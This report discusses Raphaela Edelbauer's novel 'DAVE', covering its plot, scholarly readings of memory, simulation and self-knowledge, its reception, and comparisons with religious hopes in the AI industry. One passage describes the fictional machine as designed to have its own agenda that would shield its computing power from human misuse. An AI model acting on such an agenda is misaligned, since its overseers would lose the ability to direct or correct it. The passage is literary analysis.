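# Raphaela Edelbauer on artificial intelligence, consciousness and the tech industry

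## What is "DAVE", and where did Edelbauer speak about it?

Raphaela Edelbauer, born in Vienna in 1990, is an Austrian novelist who likes to write about impossible places. "Das flüssige Land" (2019) is set in a town that is sinking into a hollow where the bodies of murdered concentration camp prisoners still lie. "Die Inkommensurablen" (2023) follows three young people through Vienna on the eve of the First World War, one of whom shares a dream village with strangers. A later novel, "Die echtere Wirklichkeit" (2025), is about an activist group that fights for absolute truth, according to DAI Heidelberg's event announcement, *Raphaela Edelbauer*.

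"DAVE" is Edelbauer's science fiction novel. Klett-Cotta published it in January 2021, and it won the Austrian Book Prize the same year. Its characters live sealed inside a laboratory and are trying to build a conscious machine, also called DAVE. One of the programmers eventually finds out that he is the machine. Baumgart (2024), in *Chronotopische Landschaften in den fantastischen Romanen Raphaela Edelbauers*, finds Edelbauer's run of prizes and nominations surprising, because German-language critics usually give fantastic fiction little recognition. Outside literature, GDD (2025), the German association for data protection and data security, gave her its annual prize and singled out "DAVE" in its reasons.

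### Four terms

The laboratory is pursuing several goals that are easily confused. Strong AI is a machine with general, human-like intelligence, not just skill at one kind of task; the one in the novel is also meant to be self-aware. A superintelligence is a machine more intelligent than any human. The singularity is the point at which a machine repeatedly improves itself and advances beyond human understanding. Machine consciousness is the possibility that a machine has experience or is aware of itself, which is different from being good at solving problems.

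The first three definitions don't require the fourth, except for what the novel adds to strong AI. A machine could conceivably outthink everybody and experience nothing. The characters mostly don't separate the two. Brandstetter's *Beyond Knowledge* (2025) quotes, in a DeepL translation, a passage in which the narrator describes the goal as a "recursively improving, general intelligence" and a singularity, and expects consciousness to arrive with them. Advertising for the book also blurs the terms. ZKM's *Raphaela Edelbauer reads »DAVE«* (2021), an announcement from the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, describes the programmers' project as a general AI with human consciousness in one sentence and as a superintelligence in the next.

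### The story

After a short prologue on the origin of the universe, the alarm for the late shift wakes Syz, the narrator, from a nap. He is twenty-eight and a programmer, and he lives in a laboratory the size of a small city. The complete review's *DAVE*, which the critic M. A. Orthofer wrote in January 2021, gives its population as 118,998, of whom 11,654 are programmers working in three shifts around the clock. (Humanistische Union's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a review from a German civil rights organisation, has 2,000 programmers and 20,000 helpers. Orthofer's figures are so exact that they probably come straight from the text.)

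Everyone inside believes that overpopulation and climate change have made the rest of the world uninhabitable. Their only source for this is the lessons of Dr Babusch, the laboratory's raw materials specialist. Well into the story, Syz first realises that there may have been no catastrophe and that he never asked whether there was one.

Syz writes scripts, the pieces of program that should one day add up to DAVE. The staff have produced half a million of them, and DAVE is still not conscious. Syz meets Khatun Hosh, a newcomer, and falls in love with her. She tells him she is a doctor, and he is amazed that anyone there works with people. She asks why everybody pictures DAVE as male, and how a machine can save humanity if nobody has settled which problems it is supposed to solve. Syz brushes this aside as unwelcome doubt. Fröhlich, the head of research, argues that the laboratory should get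 rid of the very idea of a problem, since nothing will be impenetrable to an endless cognitive force. That hardly answers Khatun, and Orthofer considers the question of purpose a particularly good point in the book.

*Dave*, a New Books in German page that recommends the novel to foreign publishers, describes how Syz is kidnapped one night and taken to the central laboratory. The director tells him that DAVE needs a single personality to become self-aware, and that Syz will supply it. Over 200 copying sessions, he is to recount his memories, which the scientists will then program into the machine. They tell him that an algorithm picked him, and he is thrilled.

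The memories turn out not to fit. Syz describes watching a lobotomy as a young man, then learns that doctors gave up the operation centuries ago. A stranger called Mandelbrot tells him about the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick's idea that time goes round like the groove of a record, with past and future both already on the disc wherever the needle is. When Syz finds Khatun again, he is sure that seven months and three days have passed since they last met, but she thinks it was two days. He also discovers that he had a predecessor in the sessions, a former computing prodigy named Arthur Witteg, who looked like him, turned against the experiment and disappeared. According to a personnel file, Witteg had the same encounters with Khatun as Syz, and married her.

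Meanwhile the building is changing. Syz bumps his head on a wall where he remembers a window, and people who walk the corridors from memory end up in the wrong wing. The inhabitants hear that DAVE is nearly ready, work through the night and grow fanatical. Syz's best friend, Pawel, dies. In the two-hundredth session Fröhlich suddenly addresses Syz as "Arthur" and accuses him of megalomania.

Syz survives leaving the laboratory and lands in a hot, ochre wasteland full of rubbish, with the laboratory behind him as a black monolith. He meets Khatun there, but something in the way she talks reveals that she is a program. In a restaurant with mirrored surfaces, one of his reflections steps out of its frame and sits down in front of him. This is Witteg, who refuses to explain anything until Syz promises to kill him, a promise Syz breaks.

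Syz turns out to be DAVE. The laboratory is a simulation, and its floor plan is the memory palace of Witteg, DAVE's creator. A memory palace is an old technique for remembering things by picturing them in the rooms of an imagined building. The people around Syz are therefore Witteg's acquaintances, and the auditorium comes from the campus where he studied. The Witteg in the restaurant is a digital copy of him.

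Baumgart reconstructs the reasoning for building such a machine. Intelligence requires self-knowledge, but if a programmer writes that knowledge in from outside, the machine has not come to know itself. So the program contains "mirrors", small inconsistencies that DAVE has to investigate on its own. If DAVE succeeded, it would have its own agenda, which would protect its computing power from human misuse. On this reading, the impossible dates and misplaced memories are very likely part of the design, although a first-time reader could easily attribute them to an unreliable narrator.

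Mandelbrot is the hardest of the three doubles to place. At one point Brandstetter counts him, with Witteg, among the earlier versions of Syz, but later describes him as a future version that Witteg programmed into the simulation. The second description agrees with Baumgart's. The real Witteg grew older while the program ran and eventually wrote his older self into it. Syz is modelled on the younger Witteg, so he meets his future self in Mandelbrot. Baumgart thinks the plot logically needs this figure, because whoever recognises a past or present self already knows more than that self does, so the two no longer quite match, and only a future self could close the gap.

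When Syz understands all this, the program restarts and he forgets it. The novel's last paragraph returns to the alarm of the late shift and to a line by T. S. Eliot about arriving where we started. Within the fiction, the project succeeds. DAVE becomes aware of itself, in words that nearly repeat the prologue's account of the cosmos doing the same, and then loses everything. Brandstetter is less sure that everything is lost. In her interpretation, the knowledge survives the restart in hidden form, because traces of earlier rounds persist in the other versions of Syz, and he ends up knowing and not knowing at once. In Baumgart's reading, the loop erases his memory of the previous round.

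### The public record

Almost everything on the record about the book is by someone other than its author.

| Date | Occasion | Format | Text or recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2021 | "Druckfrisch", on the German channel Das Erste | Television book programme with Denis Scheck | One line by Scheck, quoted by New Books in German |
| 24 January 2021 | FM4, a radio station of the Austrian broadcaster ORF | Review by Daniel Grabner | Three sentences, quoted by New Books in German |
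| 11 July 2021 | Outdoor event in Karlsruhe | Reading, cancelled | Announcement by ZKM |
| 2021 | Austrian Book Prize | Award | No remarks by Edelbauer found |
| 13 November 2025 | German data protection conference (DAFTA) | Award with a speech in her honour | Report by GDD, quoting the speech |
| Undated | Event in Heidelberg on "Die echtere Wirklichkeit" | Literary event | Announcement by DAI Heidelberg |

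Scheck called the book "a brainwave of a novel". It is unclear whether he also interviewed Edelbauer for the programme. This is the most useful question to settle, because a television interview in the month of publication would probably have covered how she came to the subject.

The Karlsruhe reading did not take place on the planned date. ZKM marks it as cancelled and gives no reason. Its announcement describes "DAVE" as a book about the fallacy that progress, in the form of an intelligent machine, can remove every problem humanity has. That is a fair description of what Fröhlich believes and of how Syz loses his own faith, but ZKM was the organiser, so it would be a mistake to quote its text as Edelbauer's position on AI. Some of the announcement may come from the publisher. Its question about what purpose DAVE serves and who will profit from it also appears, in German, in the bookseller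 Schweitzer Online's description, and its phrase about the laboratory's blind faith in technology matches the blurb at another bookseller, Lehmanns. Both descriptions look like publisher's copy. The sentence about the fallacy appears in neither, so it may be ZKM's own.

Grabner's review is a useful check on the announcement. He thought the novel could work as a critique of unconditional belief in progress, but equally as a tech thriller or a contribution to the debate on AI and consciousness. Another announcement, in the online magazine Meer, instead emphasizes memory and space, and includes the question of whether evil machines or evil people are the greater menace. Nothing there shows that Edelbauer put the question that way.

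The 2025 prize has the same problem, because the association's report does not include a speech by Edelbauer, if she gave one. GDD reads the novel as an inquiry into what identity means when a human being continues to exist as an AI. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, who had won the prize the year before, gave the speech honouring Edelbauer and praised her "iterative, exploratory approach to AI".

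One search each for interviews with Der Standard, ORF and Deutschlandfunk Kultur, and two for her remarks on the Austrian Book Prize, found no text or recording. A search for interviews on "Die echtere Wirklichkeit" found only the Heidelberg announcement, and nobody has yet searched for interviews on "Die Inkommensurablen". This is weak evidence that she said little, because the search index holds few pages from German-language media and a prize-winning novel on this subject very probably led to interviews. For now, there is no statement by Edelbauer to cite on machine consciousness or the tech industry. This report attributes a view to her only where a document contains her own statement of it, and not on the basis of what Syz, Fröhlich or Khatun say in the novel or what critics, publishers and organisers say.

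## How did she research the novel, and what does she say about building a conscious machine?

No account by Edelbauer of her research for "DAVE" has been found, so it is unclear whom she consulted, how long she took or how much she knew about programming. The best evidence is the book and her training. According to ZKM, she studied language arts at the University of Applied Arts in Vienna. She may well have learned some computer science too, but nothing found so far shows it.

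Some of what she read is easy to spot in the novel. Brandstetter finds passages on mathematics, philosophy, theology and physics, and three places where scholarly articles on the art of memory interrupt the story, but doesn't say whether the articles are genuine. The novel also mentions Cicero and Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison design in which a single guard can watch every inmate. Its theory of time comes from Philip K. Dick, and Baumgart points out that here Edelbauer draws on science fiction instead of scientific sources.

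In "Das flüssige Land" she had used physics for the same purpose. The narrator is writing a postdoctoral thesis on the block universe, the theory that past, present and future all exist at once, and pieces of scientific prose run through the text. "Die Inkommensurablen" takes its title from the mathematics of irrational numbers and refers to Gabriel Tarde, an early theorist of imitation in society. She often works theory into her fiction. In "DAVE" the theory that the two scholars pick out is mostly about memory, time and self-knowledge, with hardly any about how to write a program, though that could simply reflect what interests literary scholars, and a programmer might notice other things.

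The novel contains a fairly detailed theory of how to build a conscious machine, but it is the fictional laboratory's theory, and it is unknown whether Edelbauer agrees with any of it.

### From scripts to a person

The laboratory first tries to make DAVE conscious by writing enough scripts. The programmers write scripts, run simulations to test how mature DAVE has become, and write more scripts. Syz explains that the simulations anticipate a future in which DAVE will go beyond the scripts by himself and "develop consciousness". Nobody has to program the consciousness, because it is supposed to appear once the rest is good enough. It hasn't appeared after half a million scripts. This doesn't refute the idea, since more scripts might still work, but the laboratory tries something else.

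Baumgart explains the reasoning behind the new approach, the "person hypothesis". To act, DAVE has to make decisions, which means putting some things ahead of others according to his motives. Having such priorities takes a degree of individuality, and therefore a personality. So the laboratory has to model DAVE on a particular person before he can act.

Meer's announcement gives a slightly different reason, which is that without a personality DAVE can't recognise himself and so can't act on his own initiative. Baumgart's reason is about choosing rather than self-recognition, and a machine could have one ability without the other. A chess program, for example, ranks possible moves without being aware of itself.

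The copying sessions put the hypothesis into practice by having Syz recount episodes that matter to him emotionally. The emphasis on emotion makes sense if the aim is to give the machine priorities. The things that frightened or shamed Syz might be a much better guide to what he would put first in a difficult situation than a complete list of his addresses and exam results.

In one session, Syz recalls watching a lobotomy, an operation in which surgeons cut connections in the front part of the brain. When he hears that nobody has performed one for centuries, he defiantly searches his mind for proof. He finds no evidence against the memory, but the scene falls apart because he examines it too hard. This reminds him of a dream that is perfectly vivid on waking but becomes more porous each time he tries to call up the image.

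Brandstetter connects Syz's trouble with his memory to the philosopher Federico Luzzi's argument that memory can at best preserve what a person already knows. On this view, Syz's search was hopeless from the start, because he was trying to verify a memory by working harder to remember it. He would have needed a document or a witness, but every document and witness in the laboratory is part of the same simulation.

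The memory might be left over from Witteg's life, or it might be one of the "mirrors", the inconsistencies planted to make DAVE investigate himself. Brandstetter treats it as one of several glitches in time and doesn't trace it to a source. A mirror seems more likely, because an impossible date would make somebody start asking questions. Either way, the memory is awkward material to copy, because the scientists want to build a personality out of scenes that the person himself can't reliably remember.

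### Living inside a memory

Cicero traced the memory palace to the Greek poet Simonides, who identified the dead after a building collapsed by remembering where everyone had been sitting. Syz reads about this technique early in the novel but can't remember it when Fröhlich brings up the art of memory in the first copying session.

The novel raises the possibility of building a memory palace for an artificial intelligence, a closed world in which pieces of information appear as objects. DAVE could then walk through his own data, which Syz has been doing all along without realising it. Baumgart describes the laboratory as a data set that has become a physical landscape only the machine can experience as a place. Near the end, Syz says he had no head at all, only the room.

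Baumgart takes this quite literally, arguing that the narrator and the world he narrates are practically identical, so the laboratory doesn't merely contain DAVE's mind. Renate Plieseis, another literary scholar whom Baumgart cites, had already argued that readers have to think of DAVE and the building together. Baumgart also sees a difference from Edelbauer's other novels, where the dream village in "Die Inkommensurablen" represents a whole society's mood and the hole in "Das flüssige Land" represents a town's shared guilt. The laboratory represents one individual, which is part of why Baumgart calls "DAVE" perhaps the most radical of the three.

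Brandstetter and Baumgart disagree about why the building keeps changing. Brandstetter thinks the changes defeat the purpose of a memory palace, which is only useful if its rooms stay where they are, and connects the rebuilding with the decay of the laboratory and the society inside it. Baumgart sees the changes as closer to a sign of progress. The building changes more as DAVE approaches consciousness, because a change in his thinking is also a change in the walls. Baumgart's explanation fits the timing better, but they could both be right, since a mind revising everything it believes about itself would probably also lose track of where it had stored things.

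### Knowing yourself from inside

DAVE's basic problem is that he can't observe himself from outside. Brandstetter compares him to a brain in a tank that can't recognise itself. Witteg's solution is Mandelbrot, the future version of Syz, who can see himself from above and keeps approaching his younger self.

Baumgart argues that only a future self will do, because anyone who recognises a past self already knows more than it did. This suits the plot well, but it sets a very strict standard for self-knowledge. People easily recognise themselves in childhood photographs, even though they know far more than the child did. The argument works only if knowing oneself means matching oneself completely at a single instant. A future self would also know things that the present one doesn't, so there would still be a gap.

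After the restart, Syz is back where he started and knows nothing, unlike the explorers in the line from Eliot, who return to where they started and know the place for the first time. Charlotte Coch, a scholar whom Brandstetter cites, thinks the repetition empties the quotation and turns it into a loop without information. On this account, DAVE can reach self-knowledge but can't build on it.

Brandstetter's own reading is more complicated and uses a classification of ignorance by the philosopher Rik Peels. Syz doesn't know who he is or where he is in time and space. At first he is in "deep ignorance", which means that he has no attitude to the matter at all. As the clues pile up, he either suspends judgement or disbelieves them. After reading in a personnel file that Witteg had married Khatun, he decides that what he saw "contradicted space, time and logic, so it had to be wrong". New Books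 in German describes the final discovery as confirming what Syz has long suspected. He then briefly knows the truth, until the program restarts. Brandstetter argues that from that point on he both knows and doesn't know, a state that doesn't fit Peels's categories and that Brandstetter calls "beyond knowledge".

Part of the case for this is that traces of earlier rounds survive in Witteg and Mandelbrot. That argument depends on whose knowledge counts as Syz's. If the three are separate people, Witteg knows and Syz doesn't, so there is no paradox. If they are all DAVE, DAVE has the knowledge somewhere, but it seems a stretch to say that DAVE knows it, just as it would be for a man who wrote a secret in a notebook and forgot that the notebook exists.

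The copying sessions offer better support for Brandstetter. In one of them, Syz describes a place in the human mind that deals with contradictions by running something like a chain of causes backwards. He compares it to a Möbius strip, a band with a single twist that leaves it with only one side. He doesn't notice that this describes his own existence well. He has also read about memory palaces while living in one. So he often has the relevant information but fails to apply it to himself, as people commonly do.

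Brandstetter is less convincing on what this means for everybody else. He concludes that people today resemble Syz because they exist in several versions on different platforms, and because constant data makes it impossible to forget. But Syz's problem is that he forgets everything at the end of each round, which is nearly the opposite of having old posts keep resurfacing.

Edelbauer might agree with all of this or none of it. Without a statement from her about the loop or the building, nobody can cite her to settle the two scholars' disagreements.

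### Could recorded memories produce a self?

The best argument in favour is the person hypothesis. A system that has to act needs some way to decide what matters, and a person's formative memories are a plausible record of what matters to them. Memory is also much of what makes someone the same person over time. Baumgart treats Syz, Witteg and Mandelbrot as versions of one person, insofar as memories establish identity. GDD describes the novel as being about a human who continues to exist as an AI, which depends on the same assumption.

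The strongest objection comes from inside the novel. The mirrors were planted because knowledge written in from outside can't be self-knowledge. If so, it is hard to see why memories written in from outside should do any better. A programmer doesn't make DAVE self-aware by typing in "you are DAVE" or by typing in an unhappy childhood. At most, the memories give DAVE a character, and he still has to discover that it is his. Witteg's design seems to allow for this, since it includes both a personality and inconsistencies that lead DAVE to discover it.

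Even with shared memories, two characters can evidently be unsure whether they are the same person. Syz and Witteg both remember growing up with an abusive father. Syz consistently calls Witteg "he", but says their past happened to "us", and at one point calls Witteg's wife "my" wife. A successful copy would immediately face the question of whether it was the same person as the original, and more memories wouldn't answer it.

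The copying sessions are also a poor test of the premise, because the human whose memories the scientists are supposedly transferring to a machine is the machine. The transfer that matters happened earlier, when the real Witteg modelled the program on himself. Baumgart notes that the novel never explicitly describes the world in which he did this, so readers have to infer it from context. The novel therefore describes the simulated procedure at length but gives much less detail about the earlier transfer, which is the one that would have had to work.

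Knowing oneself is also different from experiencing anything. Syz wakes up, falls in love and bumps his head long before he finds out what he is. If we believe his narration, DAVE has experiences from the first chapter and lacks only the knowledge that he is DAVE. The laboratory's theory is about this missing knowledge and doesn't explain why a program should feel anything. A novel with a first-person narrator can easily take feeling for granted, but a sceptic could reply that a program might produce the same narration and feel nothing.

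### Language models

No remark by Edelbauer since 2022 about language models or machine-written literature has turned up. Her latest novel is about truth in a world of fake news. However, *The truer reality*, DAI Heidelberg's announcement of an event on the book, connects the novel with conspiracy theories and "alternative facts" and mentions AI only when it lists "DAVE" among her earlier work.

AI is no longer built the way Edelbauer described it in 2021. Her programmers write DAVE piece by piece, whereas developers now train language models on practically the whole internet. An explainer published by bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, describes how the models find patterns in this text, predict the next word, and turn out to be able to do things that nobody directly trained them to do. The novel's copying sessions are a little closer to this than its scripts are, because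 they feed in a life instead of instructions, although it is one person's life and not everybody's writing. Edelbauer also has a program, Khatun, give itself away in the wasteland by how it talks, a test that no longer works well. In heise online's interview *Missing Link*, the computer scientist Karsten Wendland explains why illusion and reality are getting harder to separate in dealings with AI, and why a less romantic view of the subject seems inevitable. According to its introduction, Anthropic, the company behind the language model Claude, employs a researcher to look for signs of consciousness in AI systems and monitor their well-being, and an American charity, the United Foundation for AI Rights, campaigns on their behalf. The technology ethicist Sarah Spiekermann is more dismissive in Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025). She says that hardly anyone shares the idea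 that dead matter could come to life and have a consciousness of its own, and she attributes some of the alarm to commercial interests and a desire for attention. Those motives may explain why some people talk about conscious machines, but they don't show that those people are wrong.

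## What does she say about faith, work and hierarchy in AI projects?

Research for this report found no statements by Edelbauer on religion in AI, tech companies, programmers' work, or rank and gender. GDD lists feminist research among her fields, so she has very likely thought about gender.

The novel says a lot about faith, work and hierarchy, and it names real people. The opening chapters, which the bookseller Lehmanns offers as a sample, retell the early history of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They mention IBM as the maker of a computer, but no present-day AI company. The copyright page acknowledges a quotation from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), so Edelbauer had at least looked into one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

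### A god who exists

The prologue tells the history of the universe partly in the words of Genesis. The elements rage "wüst und wirr", the phrase a widely used German Bible uses for the earth at its start, and God still seems to hover over the primordial soup. The prologue ends with a "final apotheosis", a raising to divine rank, which DAVE will complete.

While showing Khatun round the open-plan office, Syz tells her that DAVE will lead humanity by the hand as if it were a child. He ranks the machine above any god, since gods don't exist and DAVE does. Brandstetter explains the laboratory's view that nobody will need to believe in an all-knowing being any more, because its existence will be proven. But the DAVE that Syz describes is still in the future. So far the laboratory has half a million scripts and a machine that, as Khatun remarks, seems to fail more often every year, so he needs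 faith as much as any churchgoer. He admits that he was also trying to impress her. She replies that she doesn't find the idea of a metal box taking her by the hand very appealing.

The second chapter presents four early programmers as the laboratory's saints. A huge photograph in the assembly hall shows the four, from MIT's Tech Model Railroad Club, gathered round an IBM computer in 1958. The narrator describes it as an art historian might describe an altarpiece, compares the four to the first Christians and reports that they called themselves "Priests". Some of this history is unreliable. In *Hackers* (1984), Steven Levy's account of the same group, the priests are the operators who kept the students away from the IBM machine. The chapter also credits Richard Greenblatt with inventing the programming language Lisp, which was John McCarthy's work. Edelbauer may have changed these details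 on purpose, to show rebels turning into clergy, or she may have got them wrong. The chapter does open with the admission that every movement craves a founding myth to justify its sense of mission.

The believers have split into two denominations. The Transhumanists want to merge with the machine and live for ever in a transcendent consciousness. The Neoterraner want to keep their bodies and carry enlightenment across the observable universe, with DAVE serving their curiosity as a kind of altar boy. New Books in German describes the second group as people who expect DAVE to solve humanity's problems or find another planet. The narrator considers the two positions equally legitimate.

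Near the end, the novel brings in a different religious tradition, the ancient movements known as Gnosticism. Humanistische Union quotes a passage about Sophia, the Gnostic figure of wisdom, in which everything that happens around her on earth is really an aspect of herself. The reviewer wonders whether DAVE's wisdom would then equal the goddess's. The passage fits the novel's twist better than it fits that question. Syz has been promising people a god who will lead them. He turns out to be that god, but he has nobody to lead because the people in the laboratory are simulated too.

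### Khatun's questions

Khatun suspects that the laboratory is working in the wrong order, building a universal apparatus first and looking for uses afterwards. She compares DAVE to the fitness tracker on Syz's arm, which measures his pulse, oxygen, breathing and temperature and then works out from the data what is wrong with him, and she finds this sad.

Syz answers that there are enough problems to solve, and that the Wright brothers didn't have to decide where to fly before they built an aeroplane. This is a decent argument, because people often discover the best uses of a general tool late, and demanding a full list of purposes in advance would probably have stopped work on electricity. But each pilot can choose a different destination, whereas the laboratory is planning one DAVE for everybody, so either DAVE or somebody else has to choose where everybody goes.

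Fröhlich's plan to abolish the idea of a problem goes further than Syz's reply. The head of research concedes that DAVE won't answer everything but expects the questions to disappear anyway, in what the novel calls an era of "rational control". This is plausible for some questions. Hardly anyone still argues about which bad air causes cholera, because better knowledge made the question pointless. But Khatun is asking what people want DAVE to do, and knowledge alone can't settle that. The Transhumanists want to leave their bodies, while the Neoterraner want to keep theirs. An endless cognitive force could tell both groups how to get their way and still have no reason to prefer one of them.

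Fröhlich doesn't answer her. In the laboratory, the question has already largely disappeared because people have stopped asking it. When Khatun asks what will become of the programmers once paradise is complete, Syz says he doesn't understand what she means.

She gets even less of a reply about DAVE's sex. When she interrupts herself to ask why DAVE is a "he", Syz starts his answer with "he" and doesn't explain. Brandstetter notes that no other character raises the matter. Readers eventually learn that DAVE is a "he" because Witteg modelled the machine on himself, but nobody in the office could know that. Their use of "he" may have more to do with the photograph in the assembly hall, where all the founders are male. Women do write software in the laboratory, so the job isn't closed to them.

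### How the laboratory works

The three shifts overlap, running from 6:00 to 16:00, 12:00 to 22:00 and 20:00 to 4:00. Khatun compares them to the assembly lines on the first floor. Seven sectors, A to G, divide up the scripts by content, and each programmer gets one script a month, on something such as ordering in a restaurant or returning a compliment.

Khatun starts to calculate how many scripts this makes and breaks off. The 4,000 programmers she mentions would produce 48,000 a year, so half a million scripts amount to a little over ten years' work. Syz then tells her that every human being, even an idiot, has mastered millions of them. Two million would take about four decades at this rate. Her 4,000 could be a single shift, since it is about a third of the 11,654 programmers in Orthofer's review, but even with all three shifts, two million scripts would take about fourteen years. Nobody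 in the scene concludes that the promised day is far off.

Rank depends on floor. Humanistische Union describes the power supply, service staff and craftspeople at the bottom, the programmers in the middle, and the leadership and DAVE's core at the top. The opening chapters don't fit this order so neatly. Syz looks down through a glass bridge and sees the central laboratory, where DAVE stands, fifteen metres below him on the second floor. Khatun has been working as a school doctor on the fifth floor, yet she calls medicine a typical job for "first-floorers", like her parents' work as cleaners, and counts herself among the bottom twenty per cent. "First floor" seems to refer to social class as well as location.

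Doctors rank oddly low in a sealed city that would be helpless without them. Rank apparently depends on how close a job is to the machine, and looking after people is far from it. On the way to meet Khatun, Syz buys coffee from Rosa, who is in her mid-seventies, and Rosa's nearly blind mother, whose back is bent at a right angle. He is embarrassed that conditions on the first floor force the old woman to keep working, but he takes his double espresso and gets into the lift. At the top of the hierarchy, only the professors and a few engineers may work on DAVE himself.

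Programmers can rise through performance. Humanistische Union describes contests in which they compete for hours without a break and take drugs until they are completely exhausted. Syz is an excellent programmer but doesn't take part, and his superiors pass him over.

The building helps with discipline. Mandelbrot tells Syz that Bentham's panopticon was the guiding principle behind the central laboratory and its ring-shaped layout. The surveillance system is called Red Eccles. Brandstetter draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, for whom the main effect of such a prison is that inmates discipline themselves, because they can't tell whether the guard is looking and have to behave as though he always is.

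A scene in the Lehmanns sample shows Syz doing this. During an emergency he finds an administrator's card that opens every door in the laboratory and has no name or photograph on it. He hides it in his shoe. Later he kneels and pretends to tie his laces until he is sure nobody is watching, then takes it out. Although he now has access to the whole building, he tells the story as a confession and counts both acts among his three "wrong decisions" that day. The first was straying from the others.

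Dr Babusch's lessons about the ruined world outside make leaving unthinkable. Babusch concludes that humanity is too stupid to secure its own survival, so only an objective, all-knowing AI can save it. In Brandstetter's reading, the lessons keep people humble, afraid and loyal to their duty to stay inside.

### How belief and obedience support each other

Babusch's teaching also protects the project from its own failures. Syz blames DAVE's imprecisions on the shoddiness of the "human material", which he hastily changes to "our hardware" when Khatun laughs. But the laboratory thinks it needs DAVE because humans are shoddy, so a crash that might have made people doubt the machine gives them another reason to want it. It is also hard for somebody who has spent a month on how to say thank you, and isn't allowed near DAVE, to judge how close the machine is to consciousness.

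The work itself then provides a religious experience. In DAVE, Syz calls becoming part of a collective effort "the beginning of an ecstasy" and quotes the medieval mystic Heinrich Seuse on a soul that is carried away and forgets itself. He has this experience while typing under a desk during the emergency, and when he comes round, everyone has gone down to the server halls without his noticing. The founding myth also makes exhaustion respectable. According to the second chapter, the early hackers normally programmed for 72 hours and then lay in a coma for twelve, and legend has it that one of them washed only when his friends put him under the shower in his clothes. Someone raised on these stories will probably see tiredness as a sign of devotion and not complain about the shifts.

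The emergency begins with a routine simulation called "inviting someone". DAVE cuts up the guest and throws him into the pot with onions, while serving the beef a glass of wine. Then he starts thousands of scripts at once, and the cooling fails. At first Fröhlich gives orders over the loudspeakers, but the people in the server halls no longer need them. They pull out cables by hand among machines hot enough to burn them. At four in the morning, 4,153 people climb back up. Pawel, whom the coordinators had called away, is waiting in a spotless white shirt. Syz is furious, but he soon forgives him, drinks a beer and remembers that his next shift starts in two hours.

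It is hard to say how much of this is faith. People who think the outside world is deadly would probably have fought to save the cooling system anyway. The overtime and the contests are better evidence of faith, since nobody's survival depends on them.

Obedience may also be bad for the project. DAVE can become conscious only if he investigates what doesn't fit, and Brandstetter describes Khatun, the sceptic, as a catalyst for the inconsistencies that Syz begins to notice. A fully obedient Syz would have ignored them and gone on writing scripts. The laboratory could then have worked round the clock for ever without DAVE becoming conscious, partly because its staff were obedient.

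### Comparisons with the real industry

Humanistische Union's reviewer sees much of today's digital society in the book. He or she describes Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as oligopolists that keep developing the internet and promising a better world, while society has no way to control them. The reviewer also uses Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk to illustrate the pyramid of authority. These comparisons are the reviewer's, and nothing shows that Edelbauer had these companies or men in mind.

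The reviewer's best comparison is about energy. In the novel, nothing limits the power a faulty algorithm can draw, so the lines melt, and the reviewer compares this to the growing electricity use of real server farms. The comparison with corporations is weaker, because the laboratory has no apparent customers, shareholders or competitors, and its programmers can't leave for another firm. It is more like a monastery or a secret wartime weapons project. The reviewer is more convincing about the general worry that a society can lose control of a technology when wealth and power gather around it.

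The theologian Christoph Heilig applies the religious comparison to the AI industry in *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025), an interview with his university, LMU Munich. He thinks the superintelligence has become a deity, though one closer to the Greek and Roman gods, who looked after particular parts of the universe, than to a God who exists outside it. He considers eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, the decisive element. Believers expect the superintelligence to do medical research, fetch resources from space, program itself and finally turn humans into digital beings. The laboratory's Transhumanists have nearly the same programme, and Heilig says that transhumanism, once a niche ideology, is now virulent in the industry.

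Heilig also helps explain a passage that could pass for a joke about nerds. When Khatun offers the chocolate, Syz at first refuses it and recites its sugar content, the added risk of heart disease and the damage to his cells and mental capacity. Heilig talks about Bryan Johnson, a millionaire who follows an extremely healthy lifestyle to live until a super-AI arrives and to prove himself worthy of it. He compares this to sanctification, the attempt to become more acceptable to God, for instance through asceticism. Syz's diet looks like the same thing. A little later, when Khatun asks about the programmers' future, Syz takes a piece after all.

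Heilig's main objection is moral. If a superintelligence could one day create vast numbers of happy digital minds, an ethics that only maximises happiness would require people to spare no effort to build it. He refuses to accept that people alive now should suffer for that goal. The burns in the server halls and the old woman at the coffee stand are small examples of this trade-off. He also comes close to Khatun when he says that developers of language models make decisions as if they knew what is right for humanity as a whole. He thinks an ethics that everyone can accept is an illusion.

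In LMU's interview, Heilig explains why somebody might long for a superintelligence, but he doesn't discuss work itself, such as shifts, promotion or who cleans the office. A programmer might work until two in the morning for money, out of ambition or because the problem is interesting. A hope also isn't false just because it resembles a religious one. AI systems already do research and write code, so believing that they can takes no faith, though believing that a human mind can be uploaded still takes a great deal. Heilig doesn't oppose the technology, and says that anyone who isn't fascinated by it hasn't been paying enough attention.

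Some staff at real AI companies also seem to have less faith than Syz, who brushes Khatun's doubts aside. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned of dangers including human extinction and asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise such concerns.
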